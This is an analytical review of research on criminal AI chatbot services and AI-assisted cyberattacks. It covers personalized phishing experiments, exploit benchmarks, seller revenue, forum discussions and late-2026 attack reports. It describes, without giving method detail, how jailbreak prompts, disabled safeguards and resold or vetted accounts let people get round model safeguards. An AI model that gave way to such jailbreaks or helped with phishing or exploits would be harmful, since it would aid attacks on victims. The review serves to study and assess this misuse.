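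### What newer models can do

All these results describe models from 2023 or earlier, and nobody should read them as limits on current ones.

The best recent evidence on phishing is a field experiment that measured clicks instead of opinions. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff addresses at a German university as part of its security training. For the personalized emails, a program searched the web for each recipient's email address, and small open models running on the researchers' own computers summarized the results, picked a plausible sender and wrote the message. Each personalized email cost about three cents.

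Personalized AI emails got clicks from 10.0 percent of recipients, compared with 3.7 percent for a generic email written by GPT-4o and 4.1 percent for a generic one written by a person. The generic emails are the closest match to what the Mallas produced, and the AI's did about as well as the human's. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each target got clicks from 24.2 percent.

The headline result, that personalization almost tripled the click rate, is probably an overestimate. Most of the generic emails went to staff the researchers had found nothing about online, while everyone who got a personalized email had some public information. About 600 people with public information got a generic email, and click rates in subgroups of these people ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent. Compared with them, personalization came closer to doubling the rate.

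*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, argues that the true effect is larger because the models were simple and the staff had received training and a warning. Those are good points, but the university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, an advantage real attackers don't have.

In a smaller experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that fully automated personalized emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54 percent of participants, compared with 12 percent in a control group. With 101 people in four groups, though, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between AI and the experts.

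Exploit writing has changed much more. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early sign of this, an experiment by Kang and colleagues on known flaws in real software. GPT-4, working as an autonomous agent, exploited 87 percent of the flaws, while GPT-3.5, the model behind most Mallas, exploited none.

By 2026 researchers were testing models on far harder targets. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's heavily defended JavaScript engine, along with the code that fixed each one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran code of its choice on 18 of them. Of eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken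 into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help, although the institute had not deliberately planted a way in.

AISI ran its test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so a seller who used a jailbreak prompt on the public version might not get the same performance. Makers of downloadable models can't enforce such safeguards. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that one such model, GLM 5.3, could build working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce, several times the monthly price of any Malla in the 2023 study.

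## How far the services were sold and used

The market that Lin and colleagues recorded was young and small. The first advertisement, for CodeGPT, appeared on Hack Forums on April 12, 2023. The researchers write that the number of listings jumped from two to 12 during July and August, which coincided with the press coverage of WormGPT. These seem to be counts of product launches rather than advertisements, because they match the release dates in the study's table of services (two in April, four in July, six in August, two without a date). The study found 25 advertisements. The table has no dated launch in September or October. By June 2024, the researchers knew of at least seven newer services, which they left for future work.

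Eleven sellers offered the 14 services. Most of their forum accounts were created after February 2023 and used for little except promoting these products. WormGPT's seller, however, had held a Hack Forums account since January 2021. Krebs on Security (2023) found that in August 2022 this person had begun selling Arctic Stealer, a program that steals data and records keystrokes.

Several sellers took payment through ordinary web services. XXXGPT, WormGPT and FraudGPT had storefronts on Sellix.io or BTCPay Server, which process cryptocurrency payments, and BLACKHATGPT's was on Netlify, a mainstream web host. The storefronts of XXXGPT, WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT were still open in June 2024, but this is weak evidence that the products were still available. The researchers had paid two of those three sellers and received nothing, and WormGPT's seller had already announced that the project was closing.

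### Were Mallas cheaper than malware?

Eight of the 14 services charged by the month, from $64.98 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BLACKHATGPT. WolfGPT ($150) and Evil-GPT ($10) had a fixed price. Two others charged by the message, including DarkGPT at $0.78 for 50 messages. CodeGPT and MakerGPT cost 10 "Bytes", the token that Hack Forums users trade among themselves.

Lin and colleagues argue that Mallas undercut conventional malware sellers, comparing Malla prices of $5 to $199 with $399 for the Charybdis worm, malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. But the price of one product doesn't show what malware sellers charge in general. The worm's price also appears to be a one-time payment, while Malla subscribers keep paying. Two months of BLACKHATGPT cost $398, and four months of BadGPT cost $480. The worm's buyer also gets a finished program, while a subscriber to XXXGPT got a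 chatbot that rarely wrote code that compiled.

The comparison shows that a beginner could try a Malla for less than the price of this worm, but not that working malware had become cheaper.

### What WormGPT earned

The study's only revenue figure is for WormGPT. The researchers found one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that its seller used. Public records show 84 payments to these addresses between July 20 and September 12, 2023. Lin and colleagues value the payments at $28,325, or about $15,965 a month, and call this revenue "staggering".

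The dollar figure is almost certainly wrong. The paper also gives the number of coins received, so anyone can work out the exchange rate that its dollar values imply:

| | Payments | Coins received | Value in the paper | Implied price of one coin | Coins × value in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 27 | 0.2414 | $26,783 | $110,943 | $6,466 |
| Ether | 57 | 2.4116 | $1,542 | $639 | $3,719 |
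| Total | 84 | | $28,325 | | $10,184 |

During those weeks, one bitcoin cost between about $25,000 and $30,000 and one ether between about $1,500 and $1,900, so neither implied price is possible. But $26,783 and $1,542 are very close to the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in mid-October 2023, when the researchers finished collecting their listings. They seem to have added these two prices and forgotten to multiply each by the number of coins.

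Multiplying gives the amounts in the last column, which total about $10,200. If prices from the weeks of the payments are used instead, the total is between roughly $9,700 and $11,800. The monthly figure falls from $15,965 to about $5,700.

The corrected total also fits WormGPT's price better. It averages $121 per payment, and a monthly subscription cost €109, or just under $120. The fit isn't perfect, because Bitcoin payments averaged about $239 and ether payments only about $65. The researchers say they checked that the amounts were consistent with the selling price, but they don't list the individual payments. The seller may also have had other addresses, so the true revenue could be higher.

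Even a correct figure would measure sales rather than use. WormGPT did exist at some point, since SlashNext got it to write a phishing email in July 2023. But the researchers and other buyers paid and received nothing, and nobody knows how many of the 84 payments ended that way. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos, quoted in Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, says that scammers often target other would-be scammers, especially beginners who rely on other people's tools. If he is right, WormGPT could have sold well and still led to very little crime against anyone except its buyers.

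### What was left by March 2024

Lin and colleagues kept checking the Mallas until March 2024. By then, only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked: CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT had stopped working in January, when OpenAI retired its Davinci models, and the websites of BadGPT and EscapeGPT had shut down.

All but one of the 25 advertisements were still up, FraudGPT's being the exception, although most of the products were defunct. A count of criminal AI tools based on these listings would therefore consist mostly of defunct products. Customer reviews are not much more reliable. The researchers write that Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT "continuously receive positive user reviews", yet three of those four had been defunct since January, so their reviews were either older or written by people who weren't using the product.

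Most of the free projects stayed online too. The researchers had reported them to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. In March, 63 of 73 projects (86 percent) were still online on FlowGPT and 87 of 125 (70 percent) on Poe. The reports may explain the higher loss on Poe, which had asked for the projects' names, while FlowGPT never replied. But owners also delete their own chatbots, and the study has no figure for how many ordinary chatbots disappeared over the same months. The researchers say there is no clear evidence that their reports led to the removals. A demonstration copy of XXXGPT, which advertised the commercial criminal service, stayed on Poe throughout the eight months they watched it.

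### How much people used the free projects

FlowGPT displays a usage count for each chatbot, which gives the study its only data on use by people other than the researchers. The 73 Malla projects there averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular non-Malla chatbots that the researchers picked from FlowGPT's main page. Lin and colleagues take the difference as a sign of "the alarming extent of LLM misuse".

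Chatbots with jailbreak prompts were popular on FlowGPT, but that doesn't show that visitors used them for crime. Someone who wants a model to swear, write erotica or play a villain has the same reason to open such a chatbot as someone who wants malware. The researchers applied the label "Malla" based on their own tests, not on what visitors asked. The later study of uncensored models found that their developers mostly advertised sexual role-play, and FlowGPT's visitors may well have had similar interests.

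The comparison also has statistical problems. The researchers report averages without medians, so a few very popular jailbreaks could account for most of the roughly 774,000 uses. They don't say whether a "use" is a visit, a conversation or a single message. They don't adjust for the chatbots' ages either, although one from February 2023 had much longer to accumulate uses than one from September.

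### The search for Malla output in real attacks

The researchers also looked for signs that criminals had used the services' output against real victims. They had collected malware, emails and web pages from the services, and they checked whether anything similar had appeared elsewhere.

For malware, the evidence is the VirusTotal search, which found no earlier report of any generated program. But a match was very unlikely, because the researchers searched by hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of a program changes its hash, and a model usually words its answer differently each time, even for the same request. A match would have required a criminal to receive exactly the same text as the researchers and leave it unaltered, and somebody to submit it to VirusTotal.

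For phishing, they measured similarity. They gathered 71 real emails dating from November 2022 onward and 36,343 phishing pages from November 2022 to March 2024. They turned each item into a vector, as they had for the backend classifier, and calculated the cosine similarity between each generated item and each real one:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1. The researchers set 0.9 as the threshold for a possible Malla product. The highest score was 0.64 for emails and 0.84 for web pages, so no email or web page qualified.

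This test was less strict than matching hashes, but it could still have missed most of the emails written with these services. If a criminal had asked the same service for something outside the five email prompts, such as a fake parcel notice, the result might have resembled none of the generated emails. The researchers don't report how similar a service's answers to the same prompt usually are, so it isn't clear that even two such answers would have scored 0.9. A high score would also have been weak evidence that a service wrote an email, since phishing emails about locked accounts tend to resemble each other whoever writes them.

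Then there is the size of the email sample. Suppose that one phishing email in a hundred came from a Malla and that the researchers had a perfect detector. The chance of finding none among 71 emails would be

$$0.99^{71} \approx 0.49.$$

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the range of prompts and the shortage of public data limited the search. Its result does not show whether Mallas have many real victims or none.

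### What forum users said about the tools

A better way to judge adoption is to read what potential customers wrote to each other. The largest study of this kind is by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, who work at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and went through it like this:

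1. They searched for AI-related words and kept 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and December 10, 2025.
2. A topic model, a program that groups texts by subject, sorted the threads so that the researchers could follow each subject over time.
3. Two researchers read and coded 3,203 threads. Some were random picks, some came from the topic groups, and most were threads that a language model had flagged as relevant. One of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions.
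4. They later extended the sample to July 10, 2026, and read another 575 threads.

The search words included "model" and "prompt", so many of the 97,895 threads have little to do with AI. WormGPT never appeared in more than about two dozen threads at a time.

Hughes and colleagues use the term "Dark AI" for what the Malla study calls services. They found plenty of interest in these tools but no reports of success. Users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats in which a model discussed illegal subjects, mostly in general terms. Many reviewers said the tools were not very useful, and the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned from them or used them to build working malware. When one widely reported product closed, its apparent developers wrote that anybody could get the same or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

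Discussion of Dark AI has declined since early 2024, and talk of jailbreaking mainstream models has largely replaced it. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some moved to open models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but found them slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse hard enough to hold back beginners and limit large-scale use, even though a determined person can get around them. They describe their paper as critical and this finding as perhaps counter-intuitive, which makes it a little more convincing.

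Since January 2026, forum users have widely adopted Claude for coding, as the software industry has. They mostly use it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, such as websites and scripts, rather than for malware. Skilled users benefit most, and beginners still complain that they can't get anything useful. For specifically criminal code, most people stick to ready-made scripts, some of them free. A Malla's main competitor was often free, which is another reason to doubt the comparison with a $399 worm.

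Silence on these forums may not mean that criminals have found no good use for AI. Anyone can join, and skilled criminals may not post there, or may keep a profitable method to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally produce a trade in tools and guides, which they didn't find. Their argument is reasonable for the mass market but weaker for small professional groups. A decline in discussion is also ambiguous. When talk of using AI to write spam articles fell, the same researchers took it as a sign that the method had matured and people had adopted it. The case against Dark AI therefore rests more on the poor reviews and lack of success stories while people were still discussing it than on the later decline.

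A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It counted AI terms in 373,024 posts and comments made from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large forum on the Tor network. Only 1,102 of them mentioned AI. General-purpose models and related terms accounted for 968 matches, and five criminal models (WormGPT, FraudGPT, EvilGPT, DarkGPT and WolfGPT) for 109.

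The nine-to-one ratio can't show how much more often Dread's users chose mainstream models, because the general terms include "LLM", which can come up in any conversation, and the criminal list leaves out most of the services in the Malla study. Sundriyal and colleagues also excluded the marketplaces' own discussion channels, where buyers might talk about purchases. The split between communities is more informative. The hacking community produced 62 percent of the mentions, while the communities about exploiting banks and laundering money produced eight mentions between them. The researchers see no evidence that these tools have transformed the operational end of fraud, but they can't tell whether that reflects a real limit, a delay or people's caution about discussing crime in a semi-public place.

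### New products in 2026

Sellers still advertise such services. In August 2026, news sites reported on MessiahGPT, which the security company Trellix describes as an uncensored service marketed to cybercriminals (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). Paubox, an email company, reports that its sellers advertise on BreachForums, offer 50 free queries without registration and charge from $8 a month. Trellix found several such tools in the first half of the year. One has the same name, DarkGPT, as a service from 2023. Trellix couldn't determine which model the newer tool used, according to Red Sky Alliance. These reports describe what the sellers offer and charge, but they include no customer numbers and no attacks traced to MessiahGPT.

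Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, a service that a seller advertised on the Exploit forum on August 24. The seller claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen (Markovic, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, 2026). If so, Luciferus would resemble other products that turned out to be relabelled, such as Kriminal.ai, which rents xAI's Grok according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026).

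Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. It received source code with an explanation in Russian, but did not run it. So Luciferus is a real chatbot that answers at least one malicious request, unlike some services sold in 2023. It is still unknown whether its code works or whether criminals use Luciferus.

The service's price is also uncertain. The forum advertisement lists $35 to $75 a month, while the service's own website lists $22 to $47.14. Both ranges start well below the monthly prices of 2023, as does MessiahGPT's. Cheaper models or weak demand could explain the lower starting prices.

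Some criminals seem to prefer paying for the mainstream product. The security company ReliaQuest found forum users asking for accounts in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for vetted security work, which have fewer restrictions. A seller offered such accounts at $140 and later raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. The claim of high demand again comes from a seller, but several people asked how to get an account, and one claimed to have already paid $500. Hughes and colleagues also noticed a clear increase in fake offers of Claude access during 2026.

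### Attacks reported in late 2026

The strongest evidence of actual use comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), because it concerns incidents rather than advertisements. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which the NCSC published on November 24, 2026, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organizations in several sectors. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which a model plans and carries out the steps of an attack. Security teams had developed these frameworks to test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to commercial models.

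None of the frameworks in Martin's account is a Malla from the 2023 study, and the account doesn't mention MessiahGPT or Luciferus. The most prominent framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. This looks like serious criminal use of language models, largely outside the market for branded criminal chatbots. The attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost, but they still relied on known weaknesses, and their noisy activity was easy to detect.

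Martin's article gives no count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unknown. Three weeks earlier, when the agency released its annual review, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true if attackers have been using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, or if the evidence was only just coming in.

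The NCSC's report doesn't contradict the forum research either. Hughes and colleagues stopped collecting data in July, two months before the rise began, and some of the groups using Artex have state sponsors and would have little reason to discuss their work on an open forum. Hughes and colleagues also described open models as a poor fallback for criminals whose jailbreaks had stopped working. That finding may already be out of date, since the NCSC was calling such models capable by November.
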